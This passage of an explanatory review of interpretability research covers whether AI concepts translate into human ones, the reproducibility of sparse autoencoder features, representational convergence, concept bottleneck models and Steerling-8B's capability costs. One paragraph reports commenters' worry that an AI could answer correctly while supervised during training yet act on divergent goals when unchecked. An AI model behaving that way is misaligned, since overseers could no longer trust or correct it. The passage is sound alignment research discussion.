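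If two observers have ideal models by the theory's standard, each variable in one model is a function of the corresponding variable in the other and the variables that affect a wider set of observations. Suppose a third photograph shows the same disc under different lighting, so that all three photographs share its size but only the first two share its brightness. Both observers will then have a separate variable for size, but one may have a variable for brightness where the other has one for brightness plus size, like the observer who could separate mass but not charge. If two properties always affect the same observations, condensation combines them into one variable and doesn't determine how to divide it.

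### Would an advanced AI's concepts be translatable?

Wentworth and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, disagree about how well human concepts translate into an AI's. In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that an advanced AI "doesn't have thoughts built up from the same concepts you use". Wentworth leans towards the natural abstraction hypothesis, which here means that most human concepts have a faithful and reasonably short translation into a strong AI's internal concepts. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth (2024) guesses that Yudkowsky is more pessimistic mainly because he rejects this hypothesis, and gives Yudkowsky's view a 10–20% chance of being basically right.

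Wentworth argues that if Yudkowsky is right, methods for reading an AI's internals will find only weak correlations that fail in new situations, and better tools won't fix this. An AI also could not reliably follow instructions, since it would have no faithful version of what the words mean. If the hypothesis holds, it becomes possible to read an AI's internals reliably and for the AI to follow instructions reliably.

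Wentworth and Lorell cite some evidence for convergence. People manage to communicate, children learn words from a few examples, and neural networks appear to resemble one another internally and to contain many concepts that people recognise.

Yudkowsky's reply to Wentworth was more moderate than the 2022 statement. Yudkowsky would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI, but he expects larger differences in concepts about possible actions, and the largest in concepts that depend on the thinker's own internals. For example, how easy something is to understand depends on who is trying to understand it, and an AI that has nothing like effort may have no such concept. He puts human values in the same group. He also suspects that more of the disagreement is about whether training can reliably give an AI the goals its builders intend, even if a translation exists. Wentworth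 doesn't expect current training methods to do that either.

Some commenters thought Wentworth had misread Yudkowsky. One who had worked at MIRI remembered Yudkowsky as relatively optimistic about concepts such as carbon atoms. Another argued that human values are complicated but still useful for predicting what people do, so an AI that predicts people well would represent those values.

The theory of natural latents fits Yudkowsky's distinction fairly well. Many separate parts of the world carry evidence of temperature, so different observers can find it. The theorem does not guarantee this for a concept that depends on the observer's own mind. A commenter on the forum version of *Natural Latents* similarly points out that people often care about things that ordinary sensor readings do not come close to determining.

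Wentworth imagines a capable AI that uses no human concepts and models the whole world, including people, directly as quantum fields. Wentworth and Lorell's first theorem applies even to this AI. If its description of the fields explains all the dependence between two chunks of gas, that description must determine their temperature. But the AI need not have a variable for temperature, and a person who wanted to read the temperature from its internals would have to calculate it from an enormous number of field values. The theorem guarantees that a function for this exists, but not that it can be computed quickly. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that systems with limited bandwidth will tend to represent natural latents explicitly, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that explains all the dependence between the parts of a system. This reasoning applies to real networks, which have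 limited bandwidth, but not to the imaginary AI.

In the comments on Wentworth's post, one reader asked why this would matter if the AI could answer every question in human terms. Wentworth replied that the AI's goals would still be in its own terms, so its idea of what a person would accept could differ from the person's in unfamiliar situations. Another commenter added that training can correct the AI's answers only where someone is there to check them. An AI that predicts what a person will say may answer correctly throughout training without using the person's concepts, and those answers reveal little about what it will do when there is nobody to predict.

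## Do trained networks contain one correct decomposition?

Wentworth and Lorell argue that different minds converge on the same concepts, and they cite as evidence the many recognisable concepts that researchers have found inside neural networks. If each network had a single true set of such concepts, a designer could read it off after training and would not need to impose a factorization. Many researchers hoped a tool called a sparse autoencoder would find this set, and several teams have since tested whether it does.

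### How a sparse autoencoder works

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that the model uses more features than it has neurons and stores each feature as a direction in its space of activations. A space with 1,000 dimensions can hold only 1,000 perpendicular directions but far more nearly perpendicular ones. Features stored in nearly perpendicular directions interfere little if only a few are active at once.

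A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network trained to recover such directions. It rewrites each list of activations x as

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

Here b is a constant, and the directions d₁, …, d_m form a dictionary that stays the same for every input. The dictionary often has dozens of times as many entries as x has numbers. The amounts z₁, …, z_m depend on the input, and nearly all of them are zero. An encoder computes the amounts from x, and a decoder adds up the sum. Training adjusts both to minimize

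(squared error of the sum) + λ(z₁ + … + z_m)

The first term penalizes inaccuracy, the second penalizes using many entries, and λ sets the balance. A popular variant called TopK drops the second term and keeps only the k largest amounts for each input.

To name an entry, researchers usually have a language model read the passages that activate it most strongly and write a description, such as "adverbs that express frequency". They score the description by how well a model can use it to predict which other passages activate the entry.

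*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) defines a set of features as canonical if it is unique, leaves nothing out and contains no feature that breaks down into simpler ones. Training a sparse autoencoder rewards only accurate reconstruction and sparsity, so it doesn't guarantee any of these properties.

### Dictionaries from different random seeds

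To test uniqueness, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of dictionaries on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. An algorithm then matched each entry in one dictionary with an entry in the other so that the average similarity was as high as possible. The researchers counted an entry as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

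In Pythia 160M, a small language model, two dictionaries of about 33,000 entries shared 42% of their entries. In the larger Llama 3 8B, dictionaries of about 131,000 entries shared only 30%. The share of unmatched entries fell slowly as more dictionaries were trained. With nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the entries in a typical dictionary still had no match in any of the other eight.

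Unshared entries had lower description scores on average, but many were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary responded to characters inside longer words. Someone who trained only that dictionary might never have learned that the model distinguishes these citations.

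Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement among 96 dictionaries of 16,384 entries that they trained on GPT-2. On average, an entry reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries. About half the entries were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of the others), and about a tenth were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%). Size may account for part of the difference, since Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap in smaller models and dictionaries.

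Removing the stable entries also damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-word predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable entries were rarely active and often tracked surface details such as word fragments.

Together, though, the unstable entries from one run span nearly the same region of activation space as those from another. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with 100 invented features in 32 dimensions, placing 20 of the features in a single plane. Every run recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but an entry for one of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The runs could recover the plane but not the axes within it, as with the two normal factors of the discs. The researchers caution that this may not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

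### Making dictionaries more reproducible

Longer training does not remove the instability. The unstable share in GPT-2 levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens (words or word fragments). Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types of autoencoder on the same layer and found that the type matters more than the length of training. In their table, ReLU is the original type with the sparsity penalty, HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary for several values of k at once, and JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each entry.

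| Type | Active entries per input | Variance explained | Stable entries | Unstable entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

At similar sparsity, the more accurate types of dictionary had fewer stable entries. The team avoided this trade-off by pooling the entries of several dictionaries, removing duplicates, and starting a new dictionary from the entries that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it was nearly as accurate as an ordinary one. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that changing the training method makes 65,000-entry dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 2B significantly more consistent across seeds. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) regularizes the weights for the same purpose.

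A method can find the same features on every run without those features being correct, because it may make the same arbitrary choice each time. *Aligned Training* attributes the apparent stability of archetypal sparse autoencoders, an earlier method, to starting every run from the same weights. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had used a single seed for all the dictionaries in its public Gemma Scope collection, which probably made features from neighbouring layers look more alike.

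### Missing features and compound features

A dictionary's output is a sum, so researchers can add an entry from another dictionary and see whether the error falls. Leask and colleagues did this with GPT-2 dictionaries that had between 768 and 98,304 entries. Some entries from the larger dictionaries increased the error because they duplicated what the smaller one already contained. Others reduced it by adding information the smaller one lacked. For example, a dictionary with 1,536 entries had an entry for the phrase "make sure", while one with 768 had nothing similar and was much less accurate where the phrase occurred. Of the 1,536 entries, 657 had no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary.

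A larger dictionary can also combine features that a smaller one keeps apart, so it isn't necessarily closer to the truth. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six entries describes a blue square with two active entries, "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine entries, one for each combination, describes it with only one. Both are accurate, but the second is sparser, so training favours it when the dictionary has enough room. In Garrabrant's terms, the sparsity penalty has replaced the factors of colour and shape with the trivial factorization, a single question with nine answers.

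To see whether this happens in practice, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 entries. It rewrote each direction as a sum of simpler ones, about four on average. An entry for Albert Einstein broke down into scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of an entry's components, a language model picked the right entry out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

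The components explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, so they leave much of what the entries represent unaccounted for. The study also covered only two fairly small models. It recommends trying several dictionary sizes and using the one that suits the task.

### Random baselines

Researchers can't check a real model's dictionary against the true features, because nobody knows what those are. So in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all features were equally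 common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the others almost none. The researchers attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on active entries, which leaves fewer alternative solutions.

The team then tested dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B in which every direction started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. These performed almost as well as ordinary dictionaries. Their descriptions scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for ordinary dictionaries, and single entries detected known concepts with 69% accuracy, compared with 72%. Another test measured whether one fact could be changed without disturbing others, such as making the model place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The constrained dictionaries scored 0.73 on this test and the ordinary ones 0.72.

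This constraint still allows a good deal of learning, since up to 36% of each direction's squared length can come from training. Dictionaries with fixed random directions did clearly worse at reconstruction and at changing facts. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the usual tests, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

Reproducibility across seeds is a more demanding test. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, some descriptions still scored highly, but few entries reappeared across seeds. Many entries reappeared when the dictionaries were trained on the trained GPT-2, so the stable ones probably reflect something the model learned.

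### Separating known concepts

*From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether features separate concepts that people already know. The researchers generated about 380,000 sentences labelled by voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and domain, such as science or fantasy. Most features in the dictionaries they tested responded to only one of these concepts. But each concept was spread over many features, and detecting a concept as well as possible usually took about ten features.

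The researchers then increased the feature most correlated with each concept and measured how the model's final layer changed. Selectivity is the change in the intended concept divided by the total change in the others. For one common type of autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, it averaged about 0.25, so the side effects totaled four times the intended effect. The best average, from a TopK autoencoder on Pythia 70M, was 0.84. These side effects are summed over seven to nine other values, such as "past tense" and "science". The researchers also pushed each feature to five times its highest normal activation, so gentler changes might cause less disruption.

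The effect of changing two features at once was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. So a feature can track one concept and not interact with other features, yet still change several concepts in the model's output.

Probes trained on labelled examples identified the concepts much better than the autoencoders did, unless the concepts were almost perfectly correlated. Mueller and colleagues conclude that someone who knows in advance which concepts to find should use a supervised method. However, the experiment used sentences from a simple artificial grammar and tested only four concepts, far fewer than a language model uses.

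### Why several explanations fit

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had run many tests without correcting for chance. The paper lists cases in which AI interpretability methods likewise produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

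Comparing a trained network with a random one catches some of these errors. But according to the paper, non-identifiability is the deeper problem, and it has two causes. Observations may not be enough to distinguish between explanations, as when two dictionaries reconstruct the same activations equally well. A network may also contain several mechanisms that can each produce the same behaviour, so when researchers disable one, another compensates. Restricting what counts as an explanation helps in the first case, and more targeted interventions help in the second.

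The paper therefore treats an explanation as a simplified model of the network, built to answer a chosen set of questions. Researchers should state the questions, the permitted form of the explanation and how they measure its errors. For the coloured shapes, both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, so researchers cannot use accuracy to choose between them. But someone who wants to change an object's colour and keep its shape has a reason to prefer the six-entry dictionary.

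Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, ask researchers to specify which explanations they can't distinguish with their evidence. An accurate dictionary is evidence for one sparse description of the activations, but not evidence that it is the only one. Changing a feature shows what that change does under the tested conditions, but not that the feature is the only mechanism involved.

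What researchers can identify also depends on which experiments they can run, as it did for Muñoz-Gil and colleagues' simulated observers. Joshi and colleagues give the example of sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from differences between the activations for paired texts. Under the method's assumptions, these autoencoders provably recover the concepts that vary between the texts, up to order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together, they can't separate the two.

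### Convergence between networks

The main evidence on the other side comes from comparisons between networks. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that networks trained on different data and for different tasks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They measured how similar two inputs are to a network by taking the dot product of their representations. For each input, they then listed its nearest neighbours in two networks and counted how many neighbours the lists shared.

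Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that performed well on more tasks had more similar representations. They also compared vision models given pictures from Wikipedia with language models given only the captions. Better language models matched the vision models more closely on which items were represented as similar. Huh and colleagues suggest that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so more general models have fewer options. But even the best match between vision and language models scored only about 0.16 out of 1, and the researchers left open whether that is strong.

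Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some similarity measures rise with model size even when the representations are unrelated. Wider networks score higher by chance, and deeper ones have more pairs of layers to pick the best match from. To correct for this, the researchers shuffled the pictures and captions many times and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced.

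The correction reduced the correlation between a language model's capability and its overall similarity to vision models from 0.86 to 0.45, where overall similarity is a standard measure that uses all the items at once. When similarity was measured by shared nearest neighbours instead, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

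*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this comparison changes two things at once, since nearest neighbours are local and also ignore exact distances. The researchers therefore compared minimum spanning trees, which connect all the items with the smallest total length of links. Agreement on these links also survived the correction and generally rose with capability. When they also required the shared links to have similar lengths, agreement fell and the trend flattened, for both the trees and nearest neighbours.

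This suggests that whether a measure uses distances matters more than whether it is local. But the tree is only partly global, because at least half of its links join an item to its nearest neighbour.

Researchers also disagree about what such agreement means. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that there is no consensus on what representations converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that correlations can't determine what a representation is about. For example, an internal state that responds to horses and to cows seen at dusk could represent horses and sometimes be wrong, or represent "horse or cow at dusk" and always be right.

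### Shared similarities without shared features

Even perfect agreement on similarity would not give two networks the same basic features. Suppose one network stores the size and brightness of each disc, and another stores the rotated factors u₁ and u₂ from the earlier example:

| | Disc A | Disc B | Similarity of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First network | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 1 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 3 |
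| Second network | (1.41, 0) | (2.12, 0.71) | 1.41 × 2.12 + 0 × 0.71 ≈ 3 |

Rotation preserves these products for every pair of discs, along with all distances, nearest neighbours and spanning trees. The networks would therefore score perfectly on every measure described above, although neither of the second network's coordinates stands for size or brightness alone.

*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) explains that methods for aligning representations often ignore such rotations, while dictionary methods add the assumption that the underlying features are sparse. Sparsity can select particular axes, as it did in varimax. But if one network's representation is an exact rotation of another's, any dictionary that fits one will fit the other equally well once it is rotated to match. Different seeds already produce different dictionaries for a single network,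 and the similarity between the two networks gives no reason to prefer one of them.

A common dictionary is still possible in practice. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) describes learned adapters that translate the activations of several language models into a shared space. A dictionary of 32,768 entries, trained in this space on activations from four models, left 13–15% of the variance unexplained. It also worked for a fifth model, OLMo, without retraining. Across 590 candidate features, the inputs that activated the same feature most strongly in different models had a median overlap of 0.57, about the same as two lists of 100 inputs that share 73.

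This is evidence that one vocabulary can describe several models reasonably well. But the adapters were trained to bring the models into a common space, and a dictionary trained there with another seed might describe them equally well with different features.

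## What does a fixed set of concepts cost in capability?

If many sets of features describe a trained network about equally well, a designer who wants readable internals may prefer to choose the concepts before training. The usual objection is that a model restricted to human concepts will perform worse. How much performance drops depends on what the concepts leave out and how much of the computation has to go through them.

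### Concept bottleneck models

In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived an older design that had fallen behind ordinary neural networks in accuracy. The model computes its prediction as f(g(x)), where g turns an input x, such as an X-ray, into one number per concept, and f computes the prediction from those numbers alone. The researchers resize one layer of an ordinary network to have one neuron per concept, and during training they penalize the difference between each neuron's output and its concept's label. If the trained model mistakes an artefact for a bone spur, a radiologist can correct that number and see how the prediction changes.

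The researchers tried the design on two tasks. One was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint space. The other was to classify 11,788 bird photographs into 200 species, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as whether the wings are black. They trained g and f together, one after the other, or separately. In separate training, f learned from the true concept values.

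| Model | Typical error in X-ray grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Ordinary network with concepts as extra training targets | 0.425 | 16.2% |
| Bottleneck, g and f trained together | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Bottleneck, g trained before f | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Bottleneck, g and f trained separately | 0.435 | 24.0% |

On the X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce performance. Radiologists use these same concepts to assign the grade, so they probably contain most of the information the task requires. On the bird images, every bottleneck model performed worse than the ordinary network. Training g and f together closed much of the gap, but it also lets the network adjust the concepts to suit the task, which can lead to concept leakage.

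The networks in the second row of the table learned from the same concept labels but did not have to base their predictions on them, and they identified birds better than the ordinary network did. So learning from the labels helped, and the loss in accuracy came from requiring every prediction to be based on them.

A bottleneck can also recover accuracy when an expert corrects its predicted concepts. Koh and colleagues simulated a radiologist by replacing two predicted concepts per X-ray with their true values, which cut the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3.

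### Missing information and awkward coordinates

A bottleneck can lose accuracy because the concepts leave out information that the task needs, in which case no choice of f can make up for the loss. It can also lose accuracy when the concepts contain all the information but f is too simple to extract it.

The set {0, 1, 2, 3} shows the difference. Suppose a model has two concepts, small/large and even/odd, which together identify every number. Let L be 1 for large numbers and 0 for small ones, and let D be 1 for odd numbers and 0 for even ones. A linear readout computes a + bL + cD and answers "inner" if the result is positive and "outer" if it is negative. To classify all four numbers correctly, it would have to satisfy four conditions:

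- 0 is outer, so a < 0.
- 1 is inner, so a + c > 0.
- 2 is inner, so a + b > 0.
- 3 is outer, so a + b + c < 0.

Adding the conditions for 1 and 2 gives 2a + b + c > 0, while adding those for 0 and 3 gives 2a + b + c < 0. Both can't be true, so a linear readout gets at most three of the four numbers right. (With a = −0.5 and b = c = 1, it is wrong only about 3.)

If the designer chooses small/large and inner/outer instead, the readout can copy the answer from the second concept. But now even/odd is out of reach, for the same reason. Each pair of concepts makes two questions easy and the third one hard:

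| Concepts in the model | Small/large | Even/odd | Inner/outer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small/large and even/odd | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Small/large and inner/outer | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Even/odd and inner/outer | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Small/large only | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| All three | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

A more flexible readout, such as a small neural network, would get every answer right in the first three rows, because the information is present there, only in awkward coordinates. It would not help in the fourth row, where the information is missing. But it is also harder for a person to follow.

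The last row uses all three splits, which lets a linear readout answer every yes-or-no question about the four numbers but gives up the factorization. This remedy needs many more variables in larger domains. With four yes-or-no factors, a linear readout needs at least 15 variables to answer every yes-or-no question about the 16 cases.

Koh and colleagues used a linear readout for the birds and a small nonlinear network for the X-rays. A linear readout gave similar accuracy on the X-rays, so these concepts do not seem awkward for this task. But with the linear readout, correcting the concepts improved the predictions less, and the researchers could not explain why.

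If the concepts are incomplete, a designer can add a side channel directly from the input to the prediction. Koh and colleagues point out that this makes corrections less reliable, because the side channel may carry its own version of a concept that a person has changed.

### Hidden concepts that conflict with known ones

A missing concept can also make the known ones misleading. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and describes every location by its distances from the North and South Poles. On the Earth's surface, getting closer to one pole means getting farther from the other. But suppose the Earth has a radius of 1 and the traveller descends from the equator to a depth of 0.2. Measured along a sphere at the traveller's depth, the distance to each pole falls from 1.57 to 1.26. The traveller is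 now closer to both poles, which makes no sense without the concept of depth.

The paper turns this into a test on the signs of three relationships. Each pair of concepts gets a plus if they go together and a minus if they oppose each other. If the product of the three signs is negative, the hidden concept "frustrates" the known pair. The term comes from the physics of magnets.

| Known pair | Sign | Hidden concept | Its signs with the known pair | Product |
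|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to North Pole, distance to South Pole | − | Depth | −, − | − |
| Positive sentiment, negative sentiment | − | Intensity of sentiment | +, + | − |
| White upperparts, gull-like shape | + | Solid wing pattern | +, − | − |

A negative product is a warning that the relationship between two known concepts may depend on something the model's concepts leave out. It can occur without any logical inconsistency. For example, the shares of a budget that go to rent, food and travel can all be negatively correlated with one another, because more of one leaves less for the others.

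To apply the test to a network, Parisini and colleagues represent each concept as a direction in the network's activations. The known directions come from a concept bottleneck model and the candidate hidden ones from a sparse autoencoder. The researchers compare directions by their effect on an ordinary classifier's prediction. If the classifier gives "yes" a probability p, and the vector g records how sensitive its score is to each activation, they compute the average of

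p(1 − p) g gᵀ

over cases where the classifier is uncertain, and use it to weight the comparison. Directions that don't affect the prediction then count for nothing. In 50 simulations each of a flat and a round Earth, this measure showed significantly more frustration on the round one. Ordinary angles between the directions showed no significant difference.

The paper also derives how accurate the best possible classifier can be if it has only the known concepts. The formula assumes normally distributed concepts with linear effects:

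accuracy = ½ + (1/π) arctan √((T₁ + 2T₂ + T₃) / (T₄ + noise))

- T₁ is the signal in the known concepts themselves.
- T₂ measures whether the hidden concepts reinforce the known ones (positive) or work against them (negative).
- T₃ is the part of the hidden signal that the known concepts allow one to infer.
- T₄ is the part that they do not.

For example, suppose a student passes an exam if study plus ability is above average, and a model knows only how much each student studied. Let study have a variance of 1, and let ability equal b times study plus an unrelated part that also has a variance of 1. Then T₁ is 1, T₂ is b, T₃ is b² and T₄ is 1. Leaving out other noise, the formula gives:

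| How ability relates to study | b | T₁ + 2T₂ + T₃ | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abler students study more | 0.5 | 2.25 | 81% |
| No relation | 0 | 1 | 75% |
| Abler students study less | −0.5 | 0.25 | 65% |
| Abler students study much less | −1 | 0 | 50% |

In the last row, studying matters as much as ability, but knowing how much a student studied predicts the outcome no better than chance because the two effects cancel out. Frustration lowers accuracy mainly by making T₂ negative. Whether it does so depends on the concepts' weights in the task.

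Parisini and colleagues checked this on 600 synthetic data sets. Concept bottleneck models were significantly less accurate when the hidden concepts conflicted with the known ones than when they reinforced them, and they also predicted the known concepts less well. Ordinary networks did about equally well in both cases, so the task itself was no harder.

The evidence from real data is weaker. The researchers used the second and third examples in the table of signs, detecting sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines and telling gulls from terns in photographs. For each task, they trained one bottleneck model with only the known pair of concepts and another with the third concept added. The addition reduced the measured frustration in both tasks, but only just significantly (p = 0.049), based on ten overlapping splits of the data. The researchers also chose concepts they already knew had conflicting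 signs. In practice, the missing concept would be unknown, and finding it would rely on a sparse autoencoder, whose features can change with the random seed.

### How Steerling-8B divides its hidden state

Language has far too many relevant concepts for anyone to list them all. Guide Labs' Steerling-8B therefore combines human-chosen concepts with two other routes for information. A transformer with 32 layers first turns the text into a hidden state h, a list of 4,096 numbers for each position. A concept module then writes this state as a sum, which Madsen and colleagues give as

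h = k + u + ε

- k is the contribution of the 33,732 known concepts in Guide Labs' library.
- u is the contribution of 101,196 discovered concepts, which the model learns without labels.
- ε is the residual, which is whatever remains.

Each concept has a learned direction and, at each position in the text, an activation between 0 and 1. The contribution k is the sum of the known concepts' directions, each multiplied by its activation, and u is the same sum for the discovered concepts. In the final version, at most 32 known and 128 discovered concepts are active at a position.

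The model gives each word (or word fragment) y in its vocabulary a score by multiplying the hidden state by a list of weights W_y. This step is linear, so the score splits in the same way:

score(y) = k·W_y + u·W_y + ε·W_y

If a word scores 10, for instance, the known concepts might contribute 6, the discovered ones 3 and the residual 1. The 6 and the 3 split further into contributions from single concepts, and both splits are exact.

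Because ε is defined as the remainder, the three parts always add up to the original hidden state. The split therefore loses no information and works on any network's hidden state. Any loss of capability would come from training the model to make k and u large and meaningful.

Part of that training teaches the model when each known concept is present. The labels only record that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk of text, so the model combines its probabilities p₁, p₂, … for the positions in the chunk into the probability that the concept occurs at least once:

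1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

Three positions with a probability of 0.5 each give 0.875. Training compares this number with the label. It also pushes the discovered concepts to represent what the known ones leave out, and penalizes correlation between the two. Sometimes it randomly removes the residual so that the model learns not to depend on it.

Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) lists some of the concepts the model learned without labels, including British spellings, the word "you" in six languages, and typing errors. The discovered concepts were somewhat less coherent than the known ones on the company's own measure, typically scoring 0.20–0.30 compared with 0.35–0.45.

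After the main stages of training, concepts accounted for about 88% of the total size of the contributions to the scores. This figure combines known and discovered concepts, so it does not show how much the human-chosen ones contributed.

### Removing the residual

Guide Labs' results on the residual seem to conflict. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier design without a residual, in which all the information had to pass through known or discovered concepts. At three model sizes, its accuracy on five benchmarks nearly matched that of ordinary models with the same transformer. The paper calls interpretability a "fixed tax".

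Madsen and colleagues later trained models of about a billion parameters with and without the residual. Without it, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a passage, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%, where guessing would give 25%. One possible reason for the difference is a memory-saving change. In the newer design, the directions of all the discovered concepts lie in a space of only 256 dimensions, while the hidden state of these test models had 2,304. Without a residual, the known concepts would have to supply everything outside that space.

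Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. The residual could still be important during training, because a model may need it while its concepts are poor and rely on it less as they improve. The benchmarks may also depend less on the residual than ordinary text prediction does.

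### What the scaling runs measured

To find out whether the concept module reduces capability more in larger models, Madsen and colleagues trained two types of language model, each with and without the module. Autoregressive models predict text one token at a time, as most language models do. Diffusion models, such as Steerling-8B, fill in hidden tokens within a block of text. For each of the four combinations, the researchers trained several model sizes at each of four compute budgets and estimated the lowest loss each budget could achieve. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. They then fitted a power law, in which loss is proportional to compute raised to a negative exponent.

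| Model type | Exponent | Reduction in loss from ten times more compute |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | −0.060 | 13% |
| Autoregressive with concepts | −0.070 | 15% |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | 11% |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 | 15% |

Madsen and colleagues describe the concept module's effect as a small, fixed offset in these exponents. The models with concepts improve faster by this measure, which the researchers attribute to a handicap of the smallest ones. The concept library is the same size for every model, so it takes up about 89% of the parameters in a model with a 10-million-parameter transformer but only 4% in Steerling-8B. As the handicap shrinks with scale, the models with concepts appear to improve unusually quickly.

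Steerling-8B provides a check on the extrapolation. Extending the power law for diffusion models with concepts predicted a loss of about 2.25, but the actual loss was 2.72. A more flexible curve, which allows the loss to level off, predicted 2.61, which is much closer but still too low. The flexible curve is also of little use for predicting the loss of much larger models, because its estimate of where the loss levels off is very uncertain (1.94, with a 90% confidence interval from about 0.14 to 2.47).

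These runs are good evidence that the penalty does not grow rapidly over the range they cover. But the paired models were all much smaller than Steerling-8B, so the runs do not directly measure the penalty at 8 billion parameters.

### Comparison with other language models

Madsen and colleagues also compared Steerling-8B with open models of similar size, most of which used 2 to 16 times more training compute. The averages below cover seven benchmarks for the base models and six for the versions trained to follow instructions.

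| Model | Base version | Instruction-following version |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The base version of Steerling-8B scored about 11% below the average of the other six models, and the instruction-following version scored about 26% below the average of the other five. LLaDA is probably the most informative comparison because it is also a diffusion model. Its instruction-following version solved 79% of the school-level word problems in the GSM8K benchmark, compared with 49% for Steerling-8B.

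The concepts may have little to do with this gap. Besides using less compute, Steerling-8B initially trained on too little mathematics and code, and much of that training hid too large a share of the text. A second training stage with a better data mixture and less hidden text raised its GSM8K score from 14% to 44%. The comparison shows that a model with a concept module can perform this well, but not how well the same model would have done without one.

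It is also a modest level by current standards. Nobody has reported a model of this kind at the scale of the leading systems. The concept module would make up less than 1% of the parameters at that scale, but that share does not determine its effect on performance.

The evidence also doesn't cover long reasoning. Steerling-8B's training ended with supervised fine-tuning on example conversations and didn't include the reinforcement learning that developers commonly use to teach models to work through long problems. Small losses could add up over many steps. If a model could never recover from a mistake, for example, it would finish a thousand steps 37% of the time with a 99.9% success rate per step, but only 14% of the time with a 99.8% rate. Real models can correct some of their mistakes, so only a direct test could show whether the concepts affect long reasoning.

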